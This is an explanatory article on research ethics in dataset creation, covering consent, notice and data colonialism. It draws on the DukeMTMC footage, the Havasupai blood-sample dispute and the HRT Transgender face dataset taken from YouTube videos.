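# Power differences between dataset researchers and the people they collect data about

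## Who makes datasets about people, and what consent and notice mean

Engineers train machine-learning systems on datasets, which are large collections of examples such as photographs, voice recordings or social media posts. Many of these examples come from people. A *dataset researcher* is anyone in a university, company or public body who decides what a dataset contains and collects it. A *data subject* is a person whose image, voice, words or other data are in it. The two seldom meet, and most disputes over such datasets concern what the researcher owes the data subject, such as a request for permission, notice that the dataset exists, a way to opt out, or some share in the results.

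In 2014 a team used surveillance footage from eight cameras on Duke University's campus to make DukeMTMC, a dataset for developing software that follows a person from one camera to the next. The team chose the cameras, the purpose and the terms of release, and offered the footage openly to researchers in the United States, Europe and China. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how machine-learning researchers build and use datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) report that the people in the footage had not consented. Students might have noticed the cameras on their way to class, but they could not have known that laboratories on three continents would study how they walked past them.

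### How a dataset of people comes about

Dataset researchers choose a question and a source of material, sometimes with a funder or an employer, before there is anything for data subjects to see. The question alone can do people an injustice. Paullada and colleagues describe a model trained on faces from online dating profiles to predict sexual orientation; a later audit found that it relied on stereotypical choices in grooming and self-presentation. The people who posted the photographs had no chance to object to the question. In a 2020 competition in German-language processing, entrants had to use students' short written answers to reproduce a ranking of the students by IQ scores and grades.

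Collecting data used to be slow and require skilled annotators. Machine-learning researchers then turned to scraping, in which a program copies web pages in bulk. One data scientist described the practice as "if it is available to us, we ingest it". The people on those pages don't see this happening. For example, researchers filled face datasets with personal photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the knowledge of the people in them. Some photographs have open licences that permit reuse, but the photographer grants the licence, and the person photographed may have had no part in it. Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford have suggested treating data science as research on human subjects, which would give a say to ethics boards, the committees that review research on people (in US universities, Institutional Review Boards or IRBs).

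Next, a third party labels the data, attaching to each example the answer that the system should learn to give. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) draw on interviews with people who do this work in Argentina and Venezuela. The Argentine workers earned the equivalent of about $1.80 an hour. One retired Venezuelan woman labelled data on an online platform because her monthly pension came to about one dollar. These workers look at the data subject's face or read her words, but clients and managers write the categories and instructions, and a platform worker who ignores the instructions risks a ban. The data subject sees neither the label nor the person who applied it. When Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen examined the person categories of ImageNet, a very widely used image collection, they found millions of pictures of people under offensive headings, including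 racial slurs.

People occasionally discover a category through its effects on them. In 2015, hundreds of Indigenous North American users learned how Facebook defined a "real" name when its software failed to recognise theirs and the company cancelled their accounts.

At release, the researcher decides who may have the dataset and on what terms. Paullada and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers regularly distribute face images without requiring even a request form. An open release at least lets a data subject look for her own data, if she has heard of the dataset and is willing to go through a very large number of files. She cannot search a dataset that a company keeps to itself, and Miceli and colleagues note that companies that commission data often treat even its documentation as a trade secret.

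Once researchers release a dataset, strangers decide how to use it. *Secondary use* is the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which people shared it or researchers collected it. A well-known case is the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which the US National Institutes of Health collected from people of the Gila River Indian Community, who call themselves the Akimel O'odham. The dataset then went into a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and programmers have used it thousands of times as a practice exercise. The historian Joanna Radin, who traced its history, observed that people were using it to refine algorithms unrelated to diabetes or bodies.

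Withdrawal is the weakest step because removing a dataset does not remove its copies. The Duke dataset came down on June 2, 2019, after reporting in the *Financial Times* and an investigation by the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. Copies and derivative versions stayed available, and scientists kept publishing research that used them. Hundreds of researchers were also still citing and using copies of other face datasets months after their makers had removed them. If someone asks a maker to delete their image, the maker can delete only its own copy, and no body in the field can recall the rest. Deletion may also come too late if someone has already trained a language model on the data, since Nicholas Carlini and colleagues have shown that such models can reproduce personal details from their training text.

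### Consent, notice and public data

Four terms are easily confused in arguments about consent and notice. *Informed consent* is agreement that a person gives beforehand, knowing what researchers will collect, why and with what risks, and being free to refuse. *Implied consent* is agreement inferred from a person's conduct, such as posting publicly or accepting a platform's terms, without asking them. *Notification*, or notice, means telling people that someone has collected or will collect their data, whether or not anyone asks them to agree. *Public data* is material that anyone can access, such as open web pages, street footage or public records, but the term doesn't imply that a given use is fair.

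Whether data is public, whether the person it describes was given notice, and whether she consented are separate questions. Suppose a woman films herself singing and posts the video on an open page. If a researcher copies it without telling her, the video is public data, but she has had no notice and has not consented, unless the researcher treats the posting itself as agreement, which is called implied consent. If the researcher tells her that the video is in a dataset but gives her no choice about it, she has notice without consent. If she instead puts the video in a private album on a platform whose terms let the company train models on uploads, the company can claim implied consent to use data that was never public. If she signs a consent form at a laboratory and is recorded there, and the laboratory keeps the recording private, she has given informed consent and the data is not public.

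Consent and notice overlap because informed consent requires some notice. But a consent form gives notice only of the use it describes. If a singer consents to one use of a recording, and the laboratory then passes it to another team that wants to imitate voices without telling the singer, they have neither been notified of the new use nor consented to it.

European data protection law similarly separates notice from consent. According to Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, a basic idea of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is that an organisation must tell a person that it is processing her data, and for what purposes, whether or not she is likely to consent. Exemptions exist, some of them for research. Notice is useful even when people have no choice, because they need to know about a dataset before they can complain, ask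 for deletion or warn others.

The definition of informed consent depends heavily on people being "free to refuse", and implied consent seems weakest on this point. Nguyen (2024), in *From Bloody Hell to Landless Empire*, compares a user who accepts a platform's terms with someone who hands a wallet to a mugger. Both agree because they have no reasonable alternative, so their agreement changes nothing morally. Nguyen's examples are taking part in politics and paying taxes, which are hard to do without the internet. The comparison is persuasive for these cases but less so for a hobby video that nobody needed to post. It also doesn't apply to researchers who write to people individually and accept refusals.

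### Extractive research and data colonialism

*Extractive research* takes data from a group without its agreement, or beyond what it agreed to, while researchers keep the control and benefits. The idea is older than machine learning. Its best-known account is *Decolonizing Methodologies* (1999) by Linda Tuhiwai Smith, a Māori scholar of education, which opens with the remark that "research" is among the dirtiest words in the Indigenous vocabulary. Smith traces this to the European scholars, travellers and officials who came with empire, measured Indigenous people's bodies, wrote down their knowledge, carried off their objects, and then presented their own account of these peoples as the authoritative one. The book sets out questions a community should ask of any project, including who owns it, whose interests it serves and who will benefit, and argues for research that Indigenous people direct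 themselves.

In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) connect machine-learning datasets with the case of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who died in 1951. Doctors took her cancer cells without her knowledge or consent, and the cell biologist George Gey grew them into a line that laboratories still use. The researchers argue that datasets, like the cell line, reflect the power relation between the scientist and the person the material comes from.

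In *Data colonialism* (2018) and later work, the media and communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that the seizure of data is a new stage of colonialism, and they insist that they are using the word "not as a metaphor". Colonial powers seized land and labour, often on the ground that the land belonged to nobody, and the proceeds helped make industrial capitalism possible. Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now treat the traces of everyday life in much the same way, as a resource that is simply there, and design devices, platforms and contracts to extract more of it until the taking seems normal. They think this may prepare the way for a new stage of capitalism, as the earlier colonialism did.

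María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argue that a process without brutal physical violence is not colonial, and that "data extractivism" is the correct term. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2022) grant that physical violence plays a smaller part today, but reply that colonial rulers also came to replace violence with other instruments, including law and "scientific" data collection. They define colonialism by the claim of a few to the world's resources and the story of progress that justifies it.

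Copying is harder to describe as dispossession. A farmer loses a field when a settler takes it, but the owner of a photograph still has it after a researcher copies it. In *Nothing is yours. It is to use. It is to share*, a discussion on the website of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), one participant observes that dispossession implies scarcity, with one side losing what the other gains, whereas value in the digital economy is often non-rivalrous, meaning one party's use leaves as much for everyone else.

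Couldry comes closest to a reply in the introduction to INC's *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023), where he explains that the "landgrab" is a seizure of any sort of resource "in an absolute way", not literally of land. This stretches the word without saying what the data subject has lost. A better answer is that she loses control over who sees her picture, what label appears next to it, and what it is used for. Henrietta Lacks's case supports this answer, because hardly anyone thinks she was wronged by being left with fewer cells. Copying also makes the loss harder to reverse. A government can give back a field, but the makers of the Duke dataset could not get the footage back from everyone who had downloaded it.

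Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar at Yale who is broadly sympathetic to Couldry and Mejias, argues in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech* (2025) that the comparison between data and land can mislead, because it suggests that data already exists in raw form. Datasets sort people into categories, such as gender or race, and much of the harm comes from this sorting. Arun compares it to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. The objection that copying data takes nothing from people doesn't apply here, because a bad category can hurt people without depriving them of a possession.

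The objection therefore weakens the comparison with land more than it weakens the charge of extractive research, which depends on agreement, control and benefit. A research team can fail a group on all three without taking away any originals. Extractive research is also the narrower idea and the more useful one for judging a single dataset. Couldry and Mejias reserve "data colonialism" for the conversion of life into data for profit, so an academic collection like Duke's might be extractive without fitting their theory.

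### Studying the people who make datasets

If control is what matters, a study of the files alone will miss it. Much research on datasets looks for bias, such as too few dark-skinned faces in a face collection, and proposes ways to correct it. Miceli and colleagues consider this work worthwhile but insufficient. They argue that calling data biased assumes there is a true value from which it has strayed, so the remedy becomes adding more data or correcting the workers who labelled it. Facebook could have added Indigenous names to its system without ever asking who decides what a real name is, or whether it needed a real-name policy at all.

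They propose to "study up", a phrase from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who urged her colleagues to study elites as well as the poor and the colonised. For datasets, this means asking who commissions the data, what they want it for, what budget and deadline they set, and how their wishes become instructions to labellers. Under this proposal, a dataset's documentation would record these circumstances as well as its contents. Denton and colleagues, most of them then at Google, suggest examining the reasons given in papers that announce datasets, interviewing the makers, and observing laboratories at work. They think studying the makers would also take some of the burden off people who are already studied a great deal.

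Powerful organisations can obstruct this approach by declining to be studied, and secrecy and the cost of keeping records already limit documentation. Interviews with dataset makers also will not reveal what the people in a dataset think of it.

Five questions apply to any dataset about people: who decided what went into it, whether anyone asked the people concerned for consent, whether anyone told them about it, whether they could withdraw, and who gained. The last question matters even when people took part willingly. The Akimel O'odham were the subject of intense medical research, but taking part brought their community no significant fall in diabetes or obesity.

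Who makes a dataset, and how they handle consent and notice, matters most when the data is about a *marginalised group*, meaning a group with less social, economic or political power than others, and so less able to refuse or contest what others do with its data. Such groups differ from one another, and their members disagree. One Black woman may want face recognition to work as well on her as on a white man, while another may not want the police to have software that can recognise her. Denton and colleagues warn that collecting more data from people who are already under heavy surveillance can be a form of "predatory inclusion". This is a reason to ask those people what they want, but researchers can't predict their answers from it.

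Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré coined the term "data universalism" to warn against treating data practices as if they worked the same way in every place and culture, and Couldry and Mejias accept the warning. Antonio Casilli objected that loose talk of colonialism casts formerly colonised countries as victims without agency. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a review from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, found that even the literature on data justice had grown mostly out of Anglo-European universities.

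*Collective consent* is agreement that a community gives through an institution that can answer for it, such as a tribal council, in addition to or instead of each person's consent. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves, want researchers to seek it. People who share a skin colour, a gender history or a hashtag usually have no such institution, so a researcher who asks a few of them learns only what those few think.

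## The Havasupai blood samples: research beyond what people agreed to

The Havasupai Tribe has about 650 people, and its village lies at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1990, before drawing any blood, researchers from Arizona State University (ASU) got approval from the tribal council, which can speak for the tribe, and asked each donor for consent. Formally, this was more consent than most dataset researchers seek. But the tribe later banished the university from its land and demanded $50 million, because the researchers and the donors had understood the purpose of the blood samples differently.

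### A study of diabetes

John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, had worked with the Havasupai since 1963. In 1989 a tribal member, Mabel Hanna, asked him for help with diabetes, which affected 45 per cent of the men and half of the women. Martin recruited Therese Markow, a geneticist at the university. She also wanted to study schizophrenia, and he told her that the Havasupai would probably not be interested, though he did not rule it out. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Markow applied almost at once for a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe, and won it. The court was deciding whether the case could go to trial, so it took disputed facts in the tribe's favour.

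The project Martin proposed to the council had three parts: classes on nutrition and diabetes, blood tests to find people who had diabetes or were at risk of it, and a search for gene variants linked to it. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, reports that Martin repeatedly told the council that diabetes was the sole purpose. The team then took blood from more than 200 people. In return, ASU let 15 tribe members attend summer courses free and, according to Martin's later account, the tests found about two dozen people with undiagnosed high blood sugar, whom the team informed in their homes.

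In November 1991 Markow reported that Havasupai genes varied too little to explain the tribe's diabetes, but the researchers kept the blood. She, her students and scientists elsewhere later used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America. According to Drabiak-Syed, 23 papers, articles and dissertations used the samples, 15 of them on these subjects rather than diabetes. Samples also went to Stanford University, the University of California at San Francisco and a laboratory of the drug company Roche.

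### Two readings of one form

More than a hundred donors signed a form for a project called "Medical Genetics at Havasupai", whose stated purpose was "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Markow has maintained that these words allowed her to study any disease or behavioural condition in the tribe. Her side could also point to a script the team had prepared for explaining the project, which her lawyers and the university's quoted in the Arizona Board of Regents' *Joint Answering Brief* (2008): "Many of these diseases, such as diabetes, schizophrenia, depression, are complicated".

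The members say they agreed to a diabetes study. Kevin Zuerlein, who took the first samples, recalled telling each donor that the project concerned diabetes. He did not read the script word for word, though he remembered naming schizophrenia and depression as other complicated diseases. Many people were wary of signing papers, so from 1991 his successor, Daniel Benyshek, relied on spoken consent. Markow contends that Benyshek did collect signed forms, which must have gone missing when she changed universities. Benyshek told donors the research was about diabetes, and believed it himself. The members' lawyers wrote in the *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief* (2008) that many Havasupai had at first resisted giving blood and agreed because they had long trusted the researchers.

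The researchers' reading of the form is plausible for schizophrenia research on samples from donors who signed it, since it mentions behavioural disorders. It can't cover people who never saw the form. The reading is even weaker for migration research, because migration is not a disorder. A geneticist could argue that learning how genes vary across a population helps find the ones behind diabetes, but a donor could hardly have worked that out from the form. The researchers had also promised on the form that the work would take place at ASU and that all information would stay private. Markow answered that the books linking samples to names had stayed in her office, so the "information" had never left.

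ASU's ethics board did not catch the mismatch. It first approved work on the tribe's blood in January 1991, after the team had already spent a summer collecting samples. The board approved a study of schizophrenia, while the council had approved a study of diabetes, and probably neither knew what the other had agreed to.

### Discovery, lawsuits and settlement

In 1997, Martin wrote to the tribal council that a student of Markow's had examined genes for dopamine receptors, which scientists study partly for their role in schizophrenia and depression, and that the funding for this work had also paid for the diabetes blood samples. He added that Markow had gone no further because the Havasupai had shown no interest in more behavioural research. The university's lawyers later argued that the letter had told the tribe enough to sue, and that its lawsuit therefore came years too late. But the letter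 was poor notice, because Martin described one extra study, gave the impression that the matter had ended there, and did not mention migration in that passage. He learned only in 2002 that other genetic work on the samples had continued.

In March 2003 Martin invited Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member and ASU student, to hear a doctoral candidate defend a dissertation that used Havasupai blood to study migration. Tilousi asked whether the candidate had the tribe's permission. He admitted that he had not asked for it, because he thought Markow had made all the necessary arrangements. The tribe asked for its blood back, and the university refused. That May the tribal council banned ASU's professors and employees from the reservation under threat of arrest.

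The university then agreed to pay for an outside investigation by Stephen Hart, an attorney, who wrote a 152-page report. Markow has since said that the investigation found no misconduct. But Drabiak-Syed, who relies heavily on the same report, says it shows serious lapses, including the team sharing samples in ways the form did not allow.

Tilousi and 51 other members sued in February 2004, and the tribe sued in March. In 2005 a federal judge dismissed the members' claim that the researchers had failed to obtain informed consent. The judge applied the law on unwanted touching, under which a person who knows that a needle is going into her arm has consented to the needle, even if someone lied to her about the reason. Drabiak-Syed objects that the donors had agreed to a project, not merely to a needle. She compares them to someone who lets another person open one letter but has not given permission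 to read the rest of her mail. The surviving claims went to Arizona's state courts, where a judge dismissed them in 2007 because the plaintiffs had not explained how they arrived at the sums they demanded. The Court of Appeals revived the claims in November 2008.

The university settled before trial. According to *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010), it agreed on April 20, 2010 to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members. It also agreed to return the blood and the research documents, end its ethics approvals for work on the samples, list every institution that had received them, and work with the tribe for five years on matters such as nursing care in the village and funding for a high school. The return of the blood mattered most to the tribe. Thirty-two donors had died by then, and in Havasupai belief the dead cannot rest if part of the body is missing at burial.

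Markow insisted that she had been "doing good science" and that the university had settled to avoid costly litigation. No court decided whether the form covered the later studies, and Biomedical Odyssey's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024) notes that an out-of-court settlement sets no legal precedent.

### Why the harm fell on the whole tribe

Even if every donor had signed an ASU consent form listing schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration, about 450 Havasupai who gave no blood would still have belonged to a people whom scientists were linking to inbreeding and mental illness. In a 1991 grant application, Markow put the rate of schizophrenia in the tribe at 7 per cent, against 1 per cent elsewhere, and traced every case to one medicine man of the 1880s. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services for the Indian Health Service, the federal agency with a clinic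 in the village, knew of no diagnostic study that could have produced the 7 per cent figure.

Ethicists call this *group harm*, meaning that research can hurt people through its claims about a group they belong to, whether or not they took part. Removing the donors' names does not prevent it. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* warns of stigma whenever samples keep a group's label. Some of the Havasupai samples went to other laboratories with codes beginning "HAV". Markow defended the codes by saying that the letters identified the tribe but no individual. That addresses individual privacy but concedes that the samples were still linked to the tribe.

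The migration studies also hurt the tribe by contradicting its belief that the Havasupai originated in the Grand Canyon. Scientists had used the tribe's blood to support the theory that its ancestors came from Asia. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009) includes a member's complaint that the researchers "challenged our identity and our origins with our own blood". No people has a veto over what scientists conclude about prehistory, but the Havasupai could still object to supplying evidence for the theory when they thought they were helping to fight diabetes.

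The members' lawyers also wrote that many of their clients now feared visiting the clinic or giving blood for a diagnosis. The lawyers did not say which ones, and the trial judge held that against them. In *Havasupai Blood Samples*, the journalist Jana Bommersbach quotes one such donor, who no longer used the clinic where the team had drawn her blood: "I trusted them, and that was broken." About half the tribe has diabetes, so avoiding clinics is dangerous.

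Individual consent was not enough, because the 200 people who gave blood could not accept a risk on behalf of all 650 members of the tribe. Only the tribal council could weigh that risk for everyone, and it had agreed only to a diabetes study. Ethics boards had little reason to step in, because federal regulations required them to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. By 2008, official guidance also exempted much research on coded samples from their review.

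Letting a group decide also has drawbacks, since a council can refuse on behalf of members who would have said yes. The Navajo Nation declared a moratorium on genetic research in 2002 over incidents separate from the Havasupai case, and it was still in force in 2024. Biomedical Odyssey points out that the moratorium leaves the largest Indigenous group in the United States out of studies that might improve its members' medical care.

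Scientists also worried about the burden of asking again for each new use. Usborne's *An Indian tribe has settled a claim their DNA was misused* quotes David Karp, a medical researcher in Texas, who wondered whether they would need "some massive database of people's wishes". In the Havasupai case, asking again would have taken one more letter to a council that Martin already knew well. Tribes increasingly expect to be consulted in this way, according to *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*, which draws on 42 interviews with tribal leaders, clinicians, researchers and others.

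### Tuskegee and the rules that followed

The rules that ASU's ethics board was supposed to apply grew out of an earlier scandal. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, many of them poor sharecroppers, to see how untreated syphilis progressed. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin after it became an effective cure in the 1940s. The study ended only after journalists exposed it in 1972. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, and a national commission then called on researchers, in the Belmont Report, to respect people's choices, weigh risks against benefits and select subjects fairly. *Ethical Guidance in Human Paleogenomics* traces the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects, back through that report to Tuskegee.

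Tuskegee was far worse than what happened at ASU, because researchers left men untreated for a disease that could kill them. But in both cases, researchers gained people's cooperation by offering help with an illness, then pursued a purpose they had not explained. The ASU team did this after the rules written in response to Tuskegee were in place.

Critics of those rules think the story of how the rules began is part of the problem. Teachers usually introduce research ethics through a few notorious cases, and students can easily conclude that research is neutral unless someone abuses it. Students hear less about which people scientists regularly study or what universities gain from it, and they come to see ethics as a matter of each project's paperwork.

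The Havasupai case partly supports these critics. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Empire Strikes Back*, such unannounced reuse of samples had been "situation normal" in the field for decades. The doctoral student trusted his supervisor's paperwork, the board approved the proposal it was given, and other laboratories accepted the samples. But the rules also did some good, because without them Hart would have had no consent form or board records to compare with what the team did.

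### From blood to photographs and posts

The same thing can happen with photographs or recordings. People give data for one purpose, a researcher with wider interests keeps it, and colleagues who receive copies assume that someone before them got permission. The Havasupai learned about the other research by luck, and ASU kept their blood for seven years after they asked for it back. The researchers gained grants, degrees and publications from it.

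Blood is part of the body, and few people feel about a holiday photo the way the Havasupai felt about their blood. It can also reveal diseases and ancestry that the donor does not know about. However, ASU could return the tubes for the tribe to bury, while researchers cannot recall files that others have copied. Unlike users of a photo-sharing site, the tribe also had a government that could close its land to the university and sue in its own name.

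The Havasupai had met the people who collected their data and had known one of them for decades, so the later studies broke a personal trust. A programmer who scrapes a website has made no promise to anyone on it and cannot betray them in that sense. There is usually no signed form to compare with later uses of the data, only a platform's terms. But scraping is not necessarily the lesser wrong. If ASU had quietly taken leftover blood from the village clinic, nobody could have accused it of exceeding the donors' consent, but hardly anyone would think it had treated the Havasupai better.

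## Transgender people's YouTube videos as face-recognition data

The HRT Transgender Dataset consists of images of 38 transgender people, taken from videos they had posted on YouTube. HRT stands for hormone replacement therapy, in which a transgender person takes sex hormones that gradually change the face and body. Karl Ricanek, a professor of computer science at the University of North Carolina Wilmington (UNCW), led the team that collected the images and announced the dataset in 2013. Unlike many of the Havasupai donors, the people in the videos had not signed anything, and one of them learned about the dataset from a reporter nine years after its release.

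### Why people posted the videos, and why the laboratory wanted them

The videos are transition timelines, in which people film or photograph themselves over a year or more of hormone treatment and talk about the changes. Keyes, Austin and Zimmer (2020) explain in *Autobiography of an Audit* that transgender people often struggle to find reliable information about getting hormones and surgery, and that social media videos became one of their main ways of sharing it. Danielle, whose video is in the dataset, said in The Verge's *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017) that other people's montages had helped her and she "wanted to pay it forward".

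Ricanek learned of the videos after challenging his students, as a classroom exercise, to defeat face recognition. One student showed him a slideshow of snapshots that a transgender person had taken every day for two years. He thought no existing system would match the first face to the last. The available face collections did not document people before and after hormone therapy, while the videos showed the same person many times in different light and poses.

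*Is the eye region more reliable than the face?* (Mahalingam and Ricanek, 2013) tested a commercial face matcher and several standard techniques on the images, and found that the area around the eyes was a better guide to identity than the whole face. *Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation* (Mahalingam, Ricanek and Albert, 2014) reported that its own eye-region method beat two commercial systems by 77 and 56 per cent on rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top match is the right person.

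Ricanek's stated reason for the work was border security. He wanted to know what a terrorist could do after learning that hormones improved the chances of getting past a border that relied on face recognition. The 2014 paper treats hormone therapy as a way to "disguise the face". In VICE's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years*, Ricanek imagined someone defeating a billion-dollar system with five dollars' worth of black-market oestrogen. The worry has some technical support, since the matchers in his team's tests began to fail after a few months of treatment. But a terrorist would have to accept months of changes to the whole body to get past one of several border checks, and VICE points out that nobody has ever tried it. Os Keyes, who later audited the dataset, compared the idea to evading a height detector by cutting off your own legs. The FBI and the US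 Army funded some of Ricanek's other research, but he says that neither paid for this dataset and that he never gave it to a government agency.

Accounts of the dataset's size differ by a factor of about a hundred. Kayser-Bril's *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*, written for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, gives about 10,000 pictures, and Biometric Update's *Prominent facial recognition researcher scraped videos of trans people, left dataset exposed* repeats the number. Ricanek's own web page for the dataset gave a similar figure, an average of 278 images per person, or about 10,600 in total. However, Mahalingam and colleagues counted more than 1.2 million face images, and the auditors also put the total at over a million. The smaller number probably covers selected stills, and the larger one every video frame that showed a face. At 30 frames a second,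 1.2 million frames come to about 11 hours of video, or 17 minutes per person, which is plausible for people who kept video diaries.

### How the audit worked

Adam Harvey, who also investigated the Duke footage, found the dataset in 2017 and posted about it on Twitter. The Verge then interviewed Ricanek, who apologised for any pain he had caused and gave a fairly reassuring account of how his team had handled the videos. Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and Jeanie Austin of the San Francisco Public Library set out to check that account. Both are transgender, but neither is in the dataset.

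In *Feeling fixes* (2022), Keyes and Austin describe recovering old versions of the laboratory's website from a web archive and asking UNCW, under North Carolina's public records law, for ethics applications and correspondence about the project. They received about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017. The university had only fragments from before 2014, when it changed computer systems. Ricanek did not answer their questions, and Gayathri Mahalingam, the project's postdoctoral researcher, had left the university and referred them to him.

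The university's ethics board had no record of the project. It told Keyes it had not required an application because the images came from a public social media site, a position US federal rules often allow. Ricanek says the board told him he did not need its approval. The university says he made no formal application, though he may have asked informally.

Keyes and Austin object that UNCW's own policy requires a formal submission when researchers can identify an individual from their data, even if the data was public. They then showed that identification was possible. Using YouTube links almost ten years old, they reconstructed 29 of the videos, some of which had since gone private or offline, and in 17 cases found a name, an email address or another social media account. The ethics board had considered where the images came from but had not checked whether someone could trace them to a person.

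### Ricanek's defence and what the emails contained

Ricanek's team had said that the videos carried Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. This argument would have been stronger here than for Flickr photographs, because the people who chose the licence were usually also the people on screen. But Keyes and Austin found no videos with such a licence. All those they could identify carried YouTube's standard licence, which at the time prohibited copying videos for use outside the platform. The only remaining basis for implied consent was that people had posted the videos, and posting a video under terms that forbid copying is hardly agreement to let a laboratory copy it.

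He also said that he had tried to contact everyone he could find, and that nobody who replied had refused. The auditors found no trace of this in the emails, but that is weak evidence on its own, because the team would have written to people before the university changed systems, and Ricanek says he lost many messages in the change. Other evidence against his account is stronger. In 2015 Mahalingam told an outside researcher that the team had compiled the videos without the subjects' written consent, and both Danielle and Chase Ross, another person in the dataset, say that nobody contacted them. Ricanek may well have written to some of the subjects, but he told The Verge that he had asked for permission "as a courtesy", and that his team might have included people who did not respond.

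Ricanek's account of how the dataset was distributed was largely wrong. He told The Verge in August 2017 that it was only a list of links, and that he had stopped giving access to it in 2014. Keyes and Austin found the full video files in a Dropbox folder that was still open in April 2021, and found that outside researchers had received access as late as 2017. Ricanek's own correspondence also contradicts the 2014 date. When a person in the dataset complained to him in 2017, he promised to stop sharing the links "from this point forward".

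Ricanek told VICE that Keyes had hacked the folder and that he had not known it existed. Keyes replied that UNCW had handed over the link and its password with the other records. According to the audit, the folder had no password. Neither account explains the discrepancy, but no hacking was necessary in either version. VentureBeat's *How a flawed biometrics research project singled out LGBTQ+ individuals* (2022) reports that Ricanek also said the address was unpublished, that a random internet user would have struggled to find it, and that he had the folder taken down as soon as the auditors contacted him. An obscure address reduces the risk from strangers but not from people who already have the link, and Ricanek had been copied on the emails in which his assistants shared it.

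Ricanek's claim that he never shared the dataset commercially is better supported, since the auditors report no company among the recipients. He also told VentureBeat that his team used the images only to evaluate existing systems and never to train one, because 38 people are too few. The 2013 and 2014 papers mostly support this, although headlines described the videos as training data. Other researchers, however, used the dataset to develop a new recognition method (Kumar, Raghavendra and colleagues, *Robust transgender face recognition*, 2016). The difference between evaluating and training a system also matters less to the people in the videos than to engineers, because an evaluation that exposes a weakness helps developers fix it.

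He claimed that the research was about how changes in the body alter a face, not about transgender people. This is less convincing, because Mahalingam and Ricanek introduced their 2013 paper as a study of "face-based recognition for transgender persons".

### Copies that outlasted the originals

In February 2015 Mahalingam asked Ricanek whether she could send cropped images to another researcher. She pointed out that 13 videos had gone offline and that the team could not share images from them without the users' permission. Ricanek told her to go ahead, adding that he did not want to get into the habit of doing this for everyone, and the team shared the images.

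People who delete a video from YouTube have no power over copies that laboratories have already downloaded. Transgender people may have particular reasons to delete old material. Many give up the name they received at birth, and *Paradoxes of Openness and Trans Experiences in Open Source Software* describes how reclaiming past work under that name takes time and energy, if it is possible at all. Keyes and Austin found that papers using the dataset had printed people's "before" and "after" pictures side by side, showing identities that some of them no longer held.

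The emails included 16 requests for the dataset from 15 institutions in seven countries, and the team approved all of them. Some came from psychologists and marketing researchers, and one project had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, label the images. One recipient, who had requested the data as a doctoral student, gave it to his own students after becoming a professor elsewhere. A Norwegian project used the dataset although none of its members had requested it, and the auditors presume that it came from a former collaborator in India. One transgender researcher received the dataset and decided not to use it.

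Retrieving these copies would have been easier than retrieving the Duke footage, which anyone could download, because Ricanek's laboratory had made recipients sign release agreements and so had a list of their names. Ricanek took down a web page, but the few recipients who answered Keyes and Austin said he had never asked them to destroy their copies or told them that the dataset was under scrutiny. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends that anyone withdrawing a dataset publish the reasons, a timeline and rules for later access, and that future authors be asked to confirm they are not using a withdrawn version.

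The published papers are even harder to correct. The person who complained in 2017 wanted their face removed from the dataset and from articles about it. Ricanek said he would ask, but that it might be impossible to remove the image from "bootlegged copies". In 2022 VICE found the paper still online with the picture in it. Later that year Ricanek showed images from the dataset at a US government conference on identification, with small yellow blocks over the eyes. *Periocular biometrics* (2023), a review of eye-region recognition, still reported the dataset's size and main results.

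### What the people in the videos said

The public record includes the views of only a few of the 38 people. Danielle told The Verge that she did not hide her identity but that "this feels like a violation of privacy." She was glad to hear that the dataset's use was limited, especially that nobody had sold it to companies, but she said this five years before the audit showed how loosely the team had applied those limits. Ross told VICE of being "literally shocked" to learn of the dataset. The person who complained in 2017 asked Ricanek why he was featuring their images without consent. Ricanek also recalled a woman telling him by phone, "This is my biggest nightmare." She and others he spoke to worried that pictures from before their transition would become public. Some of these accounts may come from the same person.

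Keyes and Austin emailed seven people to tell them they were in the dataset, and none replied. Some may never have seen the message, and others may not have wanted to discuss old videos with strangers, so the silence is not evidence of anger or indifference.

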